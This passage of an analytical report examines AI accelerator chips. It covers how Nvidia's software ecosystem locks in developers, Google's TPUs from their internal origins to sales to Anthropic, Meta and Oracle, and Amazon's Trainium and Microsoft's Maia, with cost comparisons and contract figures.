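A chip without a cloud listing attracts too little demand to get one, and a lack of software makes this worse. With so few users, hardly anyone outside the designer's own staff has a reason to write kernels or fix bugs for the chip, so most existing code runs badly on it or not at all. Independent designers such as Graphcore, a British company that struggled with its software, are the most exposed to this problem.

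Nvidia benefits from the same process. Developers write for its chips because everyone can get them. Ríos and colleagues looked for traces of this in the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, in May 2026. Their program searched each model's description, code and research paper for terms that point to a particular chip, such as "CUDA" and "Trainium", and passed less certain cases to a language model. Of 3,876 models, 1,581 (41%) showed signs of Nvidia hardware in training, and more than 40% showed no sign of any chip. That leaves less than a fifth for all other chipmakers combined. TPUs appeared mainly in Google's own models.

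These figures are rough. Many developers who did not mention their hardware probably used Nvidia GPUs, since those are the default. The search may also have overcounted Nvidia use, because "CUDA" might appear only in sample code for running a model, which does not show how the developer trained it. It did not cover a few smaller chipmakers, including Cerebras.

### Whether the loop is weakening

Google began a serious attempt to fix PyTorch on TPUs in mid-2025. Google's first version, PyTorch/XLA from 2020, made developers mark which parts of their code to compile, and compiling took a long time. It also lacked PyTorch's usual "eager" mode, which runs each operation immediately and so makes mistakes easier to find. "Getting access through PyTorch has always been difficult," Google engineering lead Lee Howes said in The Stack's *Switching off NVIDIA AI infra could be a lot easier*.

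The replacement, TorchTPU, became open source on 20 October 2026. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), a developer can often move a program to a TPU by changing the device name from "cuda" to "tpu". Google and Meta, which built it together, confirmed that the 5,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models run this way. TorchTPU supports about 450 basic operations, but PyTorch builds many of its other functions from these. The result suggests that outright failure is no longer the main obstacle for mainstream models, though it is not directly comparable with the 44% failure rate from 2023, because popular models use a narrower range of functions than Mince and colleagues sampled.

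The serving engines vLLM and SGLang, which had previously run on TPUs through JAX, changed at the same time. Two days after the TorchTPU release, Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reported that Meta was using a PyTorch-native version of SGLang to serve models on TPUs in production, and that vLLM had an open-source equivalent. SGLang's documentation lists TorchTPU versions of several leading open-weight models, including Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The aim is that by 2027 new open-weight models will work on TPUs immediately, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *A Meta a Google AI-chipjeit használja a PyTorch-hoz* (2026). In September the engines' maintainers still gave most of their release-day support to Nvidia, with a passable version for AMD.

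A TPU can now also be the cheaper choice. Ibarra and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis compared the Ironwood TPU with two recent Nvidia GPUs, using a pre-release TorchTPU version of vLLM. At 100 tokens (word fragments) per second for each user, a million tokens cost about $0.18 on Ironwood, $0.22 on the B200 and $0.28 on the B300. Ironwood was slower in most settings, but its tokens were cheaper because it cost less per hour. Nvidia kept its lead for models compressed to 4-bit numbers, which Ironwood cannot process directly. Nvidia's largest systems also gave about 30% better value at medium response times, helped by processing prompts and generating answers on separate chips. The public TPU software did not yet have a fully optimised version of this technique.

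Those results came from one carefully chosen model and hundreds of hours of engineering. A model whose dimensions suit the TPU still takes weeks to tune, and one with awkward dimensions needs new kernels before it can match a GPU. TorchTPU has therefore made it much easier to try a TPU, but has helped less with getting peak performance from one.

Amazon released a similar tool, TorchNeuron, in the same week. According to Bishop (2026), in *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool*, it runs PyTorch code on Trainium after a basic configuration change. But compiled programs must still be recompiled for every new input size, so Amazon and Hugging Face strongly recommend padding, according to a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026).

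So the loop is weakening mainly for chips that already have a hyperscaler's backing. Google and Amazon can spend heavily on software because they can rent out their chips in their own clouds, and Google also had help from Meta. A start-up can connect its chip to PyTorch through the same interface that TorchTPU uses, but it has to pay for the kernels itself and still needs somewhere to offer the chip.

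AI coding tools could lower these costs for everyone. Kernels are a good target for automation, since a program can check their results against a working GPU version and measure their speed. If AI cut the cost of the $1 million port to $100,000, a company spending $200,000 a year would recover it in 1.7 years instead of 17, provided that upkeep became cheaper too. But AI tools had not ended the shortage of kernel engineers by September 2026. Ibarra and colleagues still gave that shortage as a reason for Google to start with the models that suit its hardware, even though Google has strong coding models. Nvidia can also use such tools to improve CUDA, so its advantage in speed could last longer than its advantage in compatibility. Chips that no cloud lists may gain the least, because both human engineers and AI tools need access to a chip to measure how fast kernels run on it.

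## Google's TPU: from internal chip to product sold to rivals

Google didn't need to persuade a cloud provider to adopt its TPU, because it also owned the data centres and the programs that ran in them. It used the chip only internally from 2015, rented it out from 2018, and began delivering it to other companies' buildings in 2026.

### A chip for voice search

Google's engineers had discussed special hardware for their data centres since 2006, but the few programs that would have benefited could run almost for free on spare processors. According to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), this changed with a 2013 projection that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the neural networks that recognised their speech would force Google to double its data centres. Google started a rush project to make an inference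 chip with ten times the cost-performance of a GPU, and kept buying GPUs for training. The team designed, built and deployed the chip in 15 months.

Most of the computation in a neural network is multiplying incoming data by a large grid of stored numbers, called weights. An ordinary processor fetches numbers from memory, multiplies them and writes the result back, and reading from a large memory takes much more energy than the multiplication does. The TPU's matrix unit reads from memory far less often. It has a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each of which multiplies two 8-bit numbers and adds the result to a running total. The weights load from the top and stay in place, while the data enters from the left and moves from cell to cell, so the chip can read a number once and use it 256 times. With 65,536 cells, two operations per cell and 700 million clock ticks a second, the peak speed is about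 92 trillion operations a second.

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an Intel processor and an Nvidia K80 GPU that Google was running in the same data centres. Their six test programs represented 95% of Google's inference work. Weighted by how much Google used each program, the TPU was about 29 times as fast as the Intel chip and 15 times as fast as the GPU. The unweighted geometric means were about 14 and 13 times. Excluding the host servers' power, the TPU did 25 to 29 times as much work per watt as the GPU.

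Response-time limits explain part of the gap. One program had to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. A GPU works best on large batches, but collecting a large batch takes too long, so the K80 reached only 37% of its top speed on that program, while the TPU reached 80% of its own.

The results are good evidence of how well the TPU ran Google's own programs, but much weaker evidence of how well it would run anyone else's. The TPU's lead over the Intel chip ranged from 71 times on one program to 1.2 times on another, because slow memory limited its speed on four of the six programs. Google ran the K80 without its speed-boost mode, which would have needed more power and cooling. Jouppi and colleagues could not publish prices, so they used power as a stand-in for cost. An outside buyer would have had to test the chip on different programs, and would still have needed GPUs for training.

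The first TPU would have been easy to install, since it was a card that fit into a disk-drive slot in an existing server. Later TPUs were much harder to install outside Google's data centers.

### From a card to a pod

Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange partial results, so Google gave its later TPUs fast, direct links to one another. It calls a group of chips linked this way a pod. A pod had 256 chips in the second generation, 1,024 in the third and 4,096 in the fourth, which Google deployed from 2020.

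*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) explains how the fourth-generation pod is connected. Each rack holds 64 chips, joined by copper cables into a 4 by 4 by 4 cube. Optical fibres link the chips on the outside of the cube to other racks, with 16 links on each of the six faces, or 96 in all. Each rack connects to 48 switches, because links from opposite faces must meet at the same switch for the network to wrap round from one side to the other. Each switch has 128 working ports, enough for two links from each of 64 racks, which together hold 4,096 chips.

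Inside the switches, tiny mirrors steer beams of light from one fibre to another. The mirrors can move in milliseconds, so Google can change the connections in a pod without moving any cables.

This flexibility matters because parts fail. Every four TPUs depend on one ordinary host processor, and a pod has 1,024 hosts. If each host worked 99% of the time and they failed independently, all 1,024 would be working at once only about 0.003% of the time. At 99.9%, the figure would be 36%. The switches let a job run on any working racks, even if they aren't next to each other. They also let Google use each rack as soon as it is ready, whereas in the third generation one late part could hold up a whole 1,024-chip machine. The optical equipment accounts for less than 5% of the system's cost.

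The design suited Google's mix of large and small jobs. In a sample from one day in November 2022, 29% of the groups of chips that users requested were smaller than a single rack, and 8% had 2,048 chips or more. Small jobs can fill the gaps around large ones, so a buyer with a single pod and only large jobs would get less out of the design. At 99% host availability, a pod can run three 1,024-chip jobs and keep the last quarter of its chips as spares, but it can run only one 2,048-chip job, which leaves half the pod idle.

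A pod was also awkward to install in a customer's building. It needed liquid cooling, switches that Google had developed itself, and software to assign jobs to racks and set the mirrors in those switches. A customer could not try out a TPU by replacing one Nvidia server, and a sale would have committed Google to installing and repairing an unusual network at another company's site. TPUs also ran PyTorch badly at the time, which discouraged most developers outside Google. Google's own staff did not have this problem, and by 2022 the company was doing over 90% of its training on TPUs.

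These obstacles made TPUs harder to sell, but not impossible. Nvidia and AMD have since started selling whole racks too, so large data-centre operators are now used to buying AI computers in big units. Google's solution was to supply the whole system. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Oracle brings Google's TPUs to its cloud, adds ChatGPT integrations*, TPUs in Oracle's data centres will connect to each other through the same direct links and optical switches. Only the connection to the rest of the building will use Oracle's own network.

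### How access widened

| Date | Who gained access | Where the chips are |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Google's own teams | Google's data centres |
| 2018 | Customers of Google Cloud | Google's data centres |
| October 2025 | Anthropic, with up to one million TPUs | Google's data centres, and later others |
| February 2026 | Meta, by renting (reported) | Google's data centres |
| April to June 2026 | Unnamed buyers | The buyers' own data centres |
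| 2027 (planned) | Customers of Oracle's cloud | Oracle's data centres |

In 2018 Google opened TPUs to any paying customer, but only on its own premises and terms. The next big change was the size of the contracts. Google's October 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth "tens of billions of dollars", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google and Meta reportedly strike new, multibillion-dollar AI chip deal* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic announced a larger agreement, which it called its most significant computing commitment so far. Tom's Hardware put the new TPU capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027, compared with about one gigawatt in 2026.

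Meta followed in February 2026 with a reported multibillion-dollar agreement to rent TPUs, on which it planned to train and run its next language models. It was also discussing buying millions of TPUs for its own data centres, but had not reached an agreement with Google. By October, according to Tom's Hardware, TPUs were running in Meta's data centres, though it is not clear whether Meta bought them outright.

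Alphabet, Google's parent company, confirmed in July that it had begun delivering TPUs to customers' sites. Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that the first deliveries were made in the second quarter and brought in little revenue, with more expected in 2027. Alphabet did not name the buyers. By October it was describing sales of TPU systems as a meaningful contributor to the growth of its cloud business, whose quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion.

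Oracle announced on 27 October 2026 that it would offer TPUs through its cloud. It will be the first hyperscaler other than Google to rent out the chips, though the neocloud Fluidstack was already running some in its own data centres. In *AI*, a newsletter post on Google's chip sales, Parekh (2026) says that Oracle will offer both of Google's eighth-generation chips, one for training and one for inference. The post also relays a report by The Information that Oracle is buying the chips and will use them to serve large customers it shares with Google. Oracle was an easier partner than Amazon or Microsoft would have been because it has no in-house accelerator that TPUs could undercut, so its decision is weak evidence of whether either company would ever list a TPU.

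In the same week, The Information reported that OpenAI also planned to buy TPUs, on undisclosed terms. OpenAI had rented some through Google Cloud in 2025, then said it had no current plans to use them. This time it was also advertising for an engineer to lead the work of making its most advanced models train and run well on TPUs. The job posting makes the plan more believable, although OpenAI already uses many kinds of chips and may want TPUs partly as a bargaining tool.

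### The size of Anthropic's commitments

The best public evidence of the scale of outside demand is Anthropic's *S-1*, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Parekh identified three TPU-related amounts in the version filed in October 2026.

| Item | Amount | How firmly it counts as TPU spending |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year leases of TPU systems through Broadcom | $161.2 billion | All TPUs |
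| Contracts with Google Cloud | $114.5 billion | Partly TPUs; the filing does not give the split |
| Possible further spending, 2028 to 2031 | $125–150 billion | All TPUs, but Anthropic has not committed to it |

The three add up to between $401 billion and $426 billion, which Parekh describes as about half of Anthropic's nearly $800 billion in computing commitments. That share is probably too high, because it treats all the Google Cloud spending as TPU spending and includes money that Anthropic might never spend. The Broadcom leases alone are about 20% of the total, and adding the whole Google Cloud contract brings the share to about 34%. Firm commitments to TPUs are therefore somewhere between a fifth and a third of the total.

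The total is also uncertain. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a much lower figure for the same filing, presumably because it counts fewer of the contracts. An amended filing a week later raised the total to $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The amendment also raised the minimum for Google to $121.3 billion, compared with $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft.

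Even the lowest of the TPU figures, for the Broadcom leases, would come to about $32 billion a year for Anthropic if spread evenly over five years. Anthropic's entire computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). That is a yearly rate of about $18 billion.

Most of this is a commitment to future spending. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft what it has committed whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver that capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. Delays in building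 data centres would therefore postpone the spending.

The leases also changed who holds the chips. According to Epoch AI, lenders provided roughly $35 billion to buy the systems for the first gigawatt or so of leased TPUs, which Anthropic leases and installs in five Fluidstack data centres. Broadcom has agreed, under certain conditions, to support much of the financing if Anthropic stops paying. Google therefore supplies the design, while another party owns the machines and a third company runs the data centres.

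Anthropic's suppliers are helping to pay for its orders. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes worth $42 billion cover part of Anthropic's chip rent, at 9% interest that builds up instead of being paid in cash. If Anthropic repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $1.54 for each dollar of rent covered. Google has also promised funding to Anthropic, and can make $30 billion of it depend on revenue targets. Anthropic has real demand for TPUs because its models already run on them, but the size of its orders partly reflects how much its suppliers will lend or invest.

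### Control, and what loosened it

For about ten years, Google decided how many TPUs outside customers could have, what they paid and which generation they got. This control made TPUs a chokepoint in their own right, because customers who left Google Cloud also had to port their code to a different chip.

It is harder to tell how much of this isolation was Google's choice. Google Cloud customers could rent TPUs from 2018, but few seem to have built much on them, judging by the open-weight models that Ríos and colleagues examined. If awkward software and the size of the pods kept outsiders away, Google's refusal to sell the hardware made little difference to them. The strong demand in 2026 does not settle the question, because by then the software had improved and customers were looking for alternatives to scarce Nvidia GPUs. Both explanations are probably partly right. The software probably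 mattered more for ordinary developers, and Google's refusal mattered more for companies like Meta, which have the engineers to port code and data centres that could house a pod.

Google believes that selling TPUs could win it up to 10% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue within a few years, according to SiliconANGLE. Nvidia's total revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, so a tenth of the data-centre part would be worth up to about $11 billion a quarter, more than a third of Google Cloud's current revenue. Selling also helps Alphabet's free cash flow, which was negative in the third quarter, when the company spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other capital projects. Google has to house and power the TPUs it rents out, and they take years to pay for themselves. When it sells a TPU, it is paid on delivery and the buyer provides the building and electricity.

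Refusing to sell would also have lost Google the sales while doing little to hold back its competitors. Anthropic was already using Amazon's chips, Meta had agreed to buy billions of dollars' worth from AMD, and all of them could get Nvidia GPUs. Google now supplies Anthropic and plans to supply OpenAI, though both companies' models compete with its Gemini. This is strong evidence that a cloud company can end up selling its own chip to rivals when they have alternatives and the profits are large enough.

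But the change has mostly helped very large buyers. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Oracle can all sign contracts worth billions, install whole pods and employ people to write kernels. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, reports nearly 100 TPU customers, including universities, retailers and trading firms as well as AI labs. That number seems low for a chip that anyone has been able to rent for eight years, and it probably leaves out developers who rent a few TPUs by the hour. As of December 2026, a small company still gets its TPUs from Google Cloud, much as it would have in 2018. Oracle may give it a second option in 2027, but only if Oracle offers TPUs to more than the large customers it shares with Google.

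The big customers have also gained some influence over the product. Google used to shape its TPUs mainly around the needs of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. *Google's AI chip business nears 100 customers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google now gets requests from outside organisations too, and that two of these requests led to new systems in November. One handles very long inputs, and the other offers stronger encryption for regulated customers. Both reuse existing chips because a new chip takes years to design, so outside customers have so far influenced how Google assembles its chips into systems more than the chips themselves.

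Google can stop renting TPUs to a cloud customer, but once a TPU it has sold is in Oracle's data centre, Oracle decides who uses it from day to day. Google then controls only the supply of the next generation. A company that has rewritten its software for TPUs needs Google to keep selling them, and Google can charge more, deliver late or supply itself first. A buyer that also runs its software on Nvidia GPUs, as Anthropic does, is much less exposed to these risks.

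### How much Google keeps

Google does not publish how it divides its TPUs between its own work, cloud rental and sales, and its share depends on whether one counts the chips it owns or only those it uses. At the end of 2025 it owned almost all of them, because it had not started selling them for use at customers' sites. Ghoshal reported in July 2026 that Google was still keeping most of its TPUs, for its own work or to rent out through its cloud. Growing sales will have reduced that share since then, but Alphabet has not said by how much.

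Google uses a smaller share of AI chips than it owns, because it rents many of them out. Epoch AI's rough figures, which cover GPUs as well as TPUs, imply that outside customers were renting about a third of Google's running chips at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's contracts should have lowered Google's own share of TPU use during 2026. The October 2025 agreement alone covered up to 2.3 million H100-equivalents, about 60% of the 3.75 million in Google's entire TPU stock at the end of that year. Anthropic's real share is smaller because Google has been adding TPUs quickly. If the stock doubled in 2026 and Anthropic received the full amount in the agreement, Anthropic would be using about 31% of the total. With other outside customers included, Google's own share could be not much more than half.

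Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July that the company's first priority was to set aside what it needed to compete at the frontier of AI development, and that it would expand TPU sales within that limit. If TPUs stay scarce, outside buyers will get what is left after Google has met its own needs, even if their contracts are large.

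## Amazon's Trainium: a cloud's own chip and its anchor customers

Amazon could offer its own AI chip in its cloud at any time, but for several years few customers wanted to rent one. Demand grew sharply only after two very large AI developers agreed to adapt their software to it, and Amazon has invested in both.

### From Annapurna Labs to Trainium4

Amazon bought the chip start-up Annapurna Labs in 2015 for about $350 million, according to Entrepreneur's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance*, which republished a Business Insider investigation. Before designing AI chips, Annapurna made Nitro cards, which AWS began using in 2017, and Graviton, a general-purpose processor introduced in 2018. Customers could rent Graviton instead of an Intel processor. Annapurna then designed Inferentia for running AI models and Trainium mainly for training them, though AWS now uses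 Trainium for both.

Most of the performance figures below are Amazon's own claims. Introl's *Amazon Trainium and Inferentia* collects the Inferentia figures, and 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) gives the latest targets for Trainium4.

| Chip | Date | Published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | Announced 2018, available 2019 | 70% lower cost per inference than comparable GPU machines |
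| Trainium | 2020 | Amazon's first training chip |
| Inferentia2 | 2023 | 190 trillion 16-bit operations a second, 32 GB of memory |
| Trainium2 | Announced late 2023 | About 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs |
| Trainium3 | Shipping from early 2026 | Up to 144 chips in a system; 30–40% better price-performance than Trainium2 |
| Trainium3SR | December 2026 | 2,200 tokens a second with Amazon's Ergo model |
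| Trainium4 | Planned for late 2027 | Up to 1,152 linked chips; 10 times Trainium3's computing performance |

A year earlier, Amazon's target for Trainium4 was only six times Trainium3's performance. Some of the increase may come from using numbers with fewer bits, since AWS described a new way of encoding 4-bit arithmetic. AI agents also helped with the design by running hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel, which made one important training circuit 30% more energy-efficient in less than a week.

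### Why Amazon aimed for cheap computing

Amazon modelled its plan for AI chips on its Graviton processor. Jassy (2026), Amazon's chief executive, told shareholders in April that Graviton did up to 40% more work per dollar than rival processors, and that 98% of AWS's thousand largest computing customers used it. He expected AI customers to move away from Nvidia for similar savings. But when AWS challenged Intel, it was a pioneer in cloud computing and its customers built on standards it had helped to set, whereas Nvidia had already set the standards in AI.

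Amazon also wants to cut its own costs. Jassy expects Trainium to save the company tens of billions of dollars in capital spending each year, far more than a chip costs to design. Trainium should raise Amazon's operating margin on inference by several percentage points compared with using other companies' chips.

According to Digital Applied (2026), Amazon's 144-chip Trainium3 system has a peak speed of about 362,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with about 360,000 trillion for Nvidia's 72-GPU Blackwell system. Each Trainium3 is therefore about half as fast as the Nvidia chip at peak, and Amazon makes up the difference by using twice as many.

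TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of $20,000 to $25,000 for a Trainium3, compared with about $53,000 for Nvidia's GB200. If the Nvidia figure is for a single GPU, 144 Trainium3 chips would cost $2.9 million to $3.6 million, while 72 Nvidia GPUs with the same total peak speed would cost $3.8 million. That saving of 6% to 25% may not be enough to persuade a developer to port its software.

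Trainium has a better case on memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the system has to read every weight the model uses. Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights per token, according to Xie and colleagues. At one byte per weight, that is 55 gigabytes per token. If the system's memory delivers 5.5 terabytes a second, a single user can get at most 100 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. *Amazon's AI Resurgence* (Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) rated Trainium best on total cost per unit of memory bandwidth.

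Trainium3SR goes further by relying on fast memory built into the chip. At 2,200 tokens a second, Ergo would need to read about 120 terabytes a second unless software shortcuts reduced that amount. Trainium4, by contrast, is supposed to have ten times Trainium3's computing performance but only five times its memory bandwidth, so it would have half as much bandwidth for each unit of computing.

Until late 2026, most of the evidence for Trainium's better price-performance came from Amazon. In November, SemiAnalysis added Trainium3 to its inference benchmark and found that it did more work per dollar than Nvidia's GB300. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers* (2026) reports an advantage of up to 2.28 times on a related test, though the Nvidia system began answering sooner. That figure is for the most favourable setting, and a developer using different models could gain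 much less.

### The early customers who stayed with Nvidia

Trainium's low price attracted few customers at first. An internal Amazon assessment from April 2024 found that AWS's largest customers had used Trainium only 0.5% as much as Nvidia GPUs the year before, and Inferentia 2.7% as much.

According to the documents Business Insider obtained, the problem was mostly software. Meta, Netflix and others had asked Amazon to support fully sharded data parallel, a training method that splits a model's weights across many chips. They would not consider training on Trainium without it, one document said. Snowflake, a data company and large AWS customer, trained its Arctic model on Nvidia GPUs because it had designed the model around CUDA. Amazon's own retail team also used Nvidia chips to build an image-creation tool.

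Amazon replied that its AI chips were still new, and that it judged them by total use and customer feedback, both of which were "growing well". It also pointed out that AWS had spent a decade building up its GPU capacity, which made Nvidia's usage very large. This explains part of the gap. But Amazon was short of GPUs at the time, which delayed services and put millions of dollars of revenue at risk. It had a strong reason to move customers to Trainium, but some of its largest customers would not accept Amazon's own chips instead of GPUs.

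Problems continued with Trainium2. TechRadar, citing The Information, reported that in early 2025 AWS told at least one customer that Trainium could match an Nvidia H100 at 25% of the cost. But the AI company Cohere found that Trainium1 and Trainium2 both performed worse than the H100, according to *Amazon “grateful” on customer feedback on its AI chips vs Nvidia’s*, telecomlive's summary of a later set of internal documents. Cohere also had very limited access to Trainium2 and faced frequent service disruptions. Amazon said it was grateful for the feedback.

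Cohere's finding is compatible with the sales pitch about cost, because a chip that did half the work at a quarter of the price would still halve the bill. But a low price helps less when the service keeps failing or the customer can't get enough chips.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Bedrock

In December 2024, AWS and Anthropic announced Project Rainier, a cluster of "hundreds of thousands" of Trainium2 chips. According to The Next Platform's *AWS “Bullish” On Homegrown Trainium AI Accelerators*, it would be five times as powerful as the GPU clusters behind Anthropic's Claude 3 models. Anthropic later trained models in its Claude 4 series there.

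By early 2026 Amazon had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic was using a little over half of Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025, or at least 700,000 chips. EconoTimes put Anthropic's total at more than a million in November 2026. Both Anthropic figures cover all of its Trainium2 chips, and Rainier may account for only some of them.

Amazon (2026) later reported much larger commitments in its April results, saying that Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of current and future Trainium chips and that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts, starting in 2027. The two commitments together equal almost twice the 3.9 gigawatts of power capacity AWS added for all purposes in 2025.

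Converge Digest (2026) reported that AWS had over $225 billion in revenue commitments tied to Trainium. Jassy put OpenAI's commitment to AWS at more than $100 billion, and Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon was $110 billion in its October filing. Together these equal roughly nine tenths of the $225 billion. The comparison is loose, because the figures come from different months and may cover services other than Trainium, but it suggests that almost all the committed demand came from these two customers.

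Amazon also runs its own services on Trainium. According to The Information, Bedrock runs most of its inference on the chip. Hundreds of thousands of customers use Bedrock, so many businesses now depend on Trainium, often without knowing it. According to *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), inference brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue, so Amazon has a lot of work it can direct to its own chips.

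AWS received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to March 2026, and over half were Trainium. Trainium's share of the new computing power was smaller, at about 35% if 1.1 million of the chips were Trainium and the other million were Nvidia GPUs with twice the peak speed. The actual share was probably lower still, since most of the Trainium chips were from the slower second generation.

### How much of the chip revenue is Trainium

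In July, Amazon (2026) reported that its chips business had passed an annual revenue run rate of $25 billion, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The figure covers Graviton and Nitro as well as Trainium, and Amazon does not publish Trainium's share.

Amazon's earlier statements give a rough idea of Nitro's share. Amazon put Trainium and Graviton together at over $10 billion for the end of 2025, and one quarter later it reported over $20 billion for a total that included Nitro. Converge Digest reports that the whole business grew by nearly 40% in that quarter, so the total including Nitro was probably about $14 billion at the end of 2025. Nitro therefore accounted for up to about $4 billion, and part of the apparent doubling came from adding it to the total. The remaining revenue could be mostly Trainium or mostly Graviton.

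Amazon earns this money by renting out the chips through AWS. Jassy estimated in April that the business would have a run rate of about $50 billion if it sold that year's chips to AWS and outside buyers, as Nvidia does. That figure depends on the price Amazon would charge its own cloud. The $25 billion is actual revenue, equal to about 15% of AWS's total in July, but it may overlap with the $25 billion Amazon reported for its AI business in the same quarter.

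### How independent the demand is

Amazon owns stakes in the companies that have promised to buy the most Trainium capacity. When it invested about $4 billion in Anthropic, the deal required Anthropic to use Amazon's chips. Amazon has also invested in OpenAI. In the first half of 2026 it spent $39.8 billion on acquisitions and stakes in private companies, compared with $1.7 billion a year earlier, though its results do not break down the total by company. Some of the money these customers spend on Trainium may therefore have come from Amazon.

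Amazon also gains from Anthropic's growth as an investor. In the second quarter of 2026 it recorded $53.4 billion of non-operating income, mostly from its Anthropic stake, compared with $16.6 billion of operating income at AWS. The gain on Anthropic is largely on paper and could reverse, but it gives Amazon a reason to offer Anthropic better terms than other customers would get.

The usual reply is that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI depends on Amazon. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is larger than its commitment to Amazon, and it has also ordered AMD chips. Stratechery's *Amazon Earnings, AWS and OpenAI, Did Amazon Solve Groceries?* put OpenAI's contracts at $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. OpenAI's late 2025 agreement with AWS was for Nvidia machines, and OpenAI added Trainium later.

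Both companies can send new work elsewhere, which is good evidence that Trainium has to compete for it. They also put expensive engineering into the chip. Ron Diamant, who helps lead Trainium's design, told Bloomberg that they would work hard to get "the last 5% of performance" out of it. But having other suppliers doesn't show that they would have committed as much to Trainium if Amazon had not invested. Sold-out chips are also weak evidence, because Jassy said in October that customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as AWS could install it. Demand that strong would help sell almost any working accelerator.

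Smaller customers provide a clearer test of demand for Trainium. Amazon lists Uber, Pinterest and several start-ups as customers, and Uber uses Trainium3 to train models for its ride service. Shopifreaks' *Amazon's Trainium AI chips gain traction with developers* (2026) reported in May that more small developers were considering a move to Trainium as its software improved. Reactor, an AI infrastructure start-up, began porting a model in March and had it running within a couple of months, with help from Amazon staff and AI agents, though it still does most of its work on Nvidia hardware. Another customer on Amazon's July list, Decart, has since agreed to sell Amazon most of its technology and team for $7.5 billion.

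So there is some independent demand, but Amazon has not published how much these customers spend. Until it does, the strongest evidence that Trainium can succeed without Amazon's money is its price-performance on outside tests.

### Systems in other companies' data centres

During 2026 Amazon moved in stages towards selling Trainium. Jassy wrote in April that it was "quite possible" Amazon would sell racks of its chips to other companies. In June Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip and AI model work, confirmed that the company was in talks with possible buyers. He named none of them but mentioned growing demand outside the US for locally controlled computing, according to ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026). On 29 October Jassy told investors that sales would begin in late 2027.

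| Status in early December 2026 | Details |
|---|---|
| Announced by Amazon | Trainium will be available outside AWS from late 2027 |
| Reported from Bloomberg's interviews | Amazon will start with complete systems, is testing them in data centres that AWS did not build, and may later sell Graviton |
| Not disclosed | Buyers, prices, volumes and who will maintain the systems |

The tests matter because AWS designs its own buildings, networks and Nitro cards to work together. A customer's data centre may have different network equipment, so Amazon's engineers are checking which kinds work with Trainium. Amazon has also brought back Mike Clayville, who helped build AWS's corporate business, to plan how to sell the systems.

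It is also unclear which generation of Trainium Amazon will sell to outside buyers. Xie and colleagues say it will sell Trainium3, while TechSpot expects it to sell Trainium4 too. Trainium4 should reach AWS around when outside sales begin, and customers had reserved a significant part of it by April, so outside buyers might get mainly Trainium3.

Supply could limit the plan more than demand does. DeSantis said the main challenge would be getting enough production from TSMC, and Voltgrid News' *Amazon Reportedly Tests Trainium Outside AWS, Sales From Late 2027* (2026) identifies TSMC's 3-nanometre process, used for Trainium3, as the bottleneck. If production stays tight, each system Amazon sells is one AWS can't rent out. Amazon would still get its money sooner by selling, as Google does with TPUs.

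### Microsoft's Maia

Microsoft has followed the same strategy, later and on a smaller scale. It announced its first Maia accelerator in November 2023 and the Maia 200 in January 2026. Like Amazon, it emphasised cost, saying the Maia 200 would deliver 30% more performance per dollar than the newest hardware it was then using. Microsoft can fill Maia's capacity with its own Copilot assistants and the OpenAI models it runs on Azure, so it doesn't need to persuade outside developers to port their software first.

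Outside customers have had much less access to Maia than to Trainium. As of October 2025, they could use it only indirectly, through Microsoft's own services. When Microsoft announced the Maia 200, it offered developers and researchers a preview of the software for adapting models to the chip, which gives much less access than a general cloud listing would. Bedrock's customers also use Trainium indirectly, but AWS rents out Trainium machines too, so developers such as Reactor can write and test their own code on them.

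## Graphcore and other independent chips offered through a cloud

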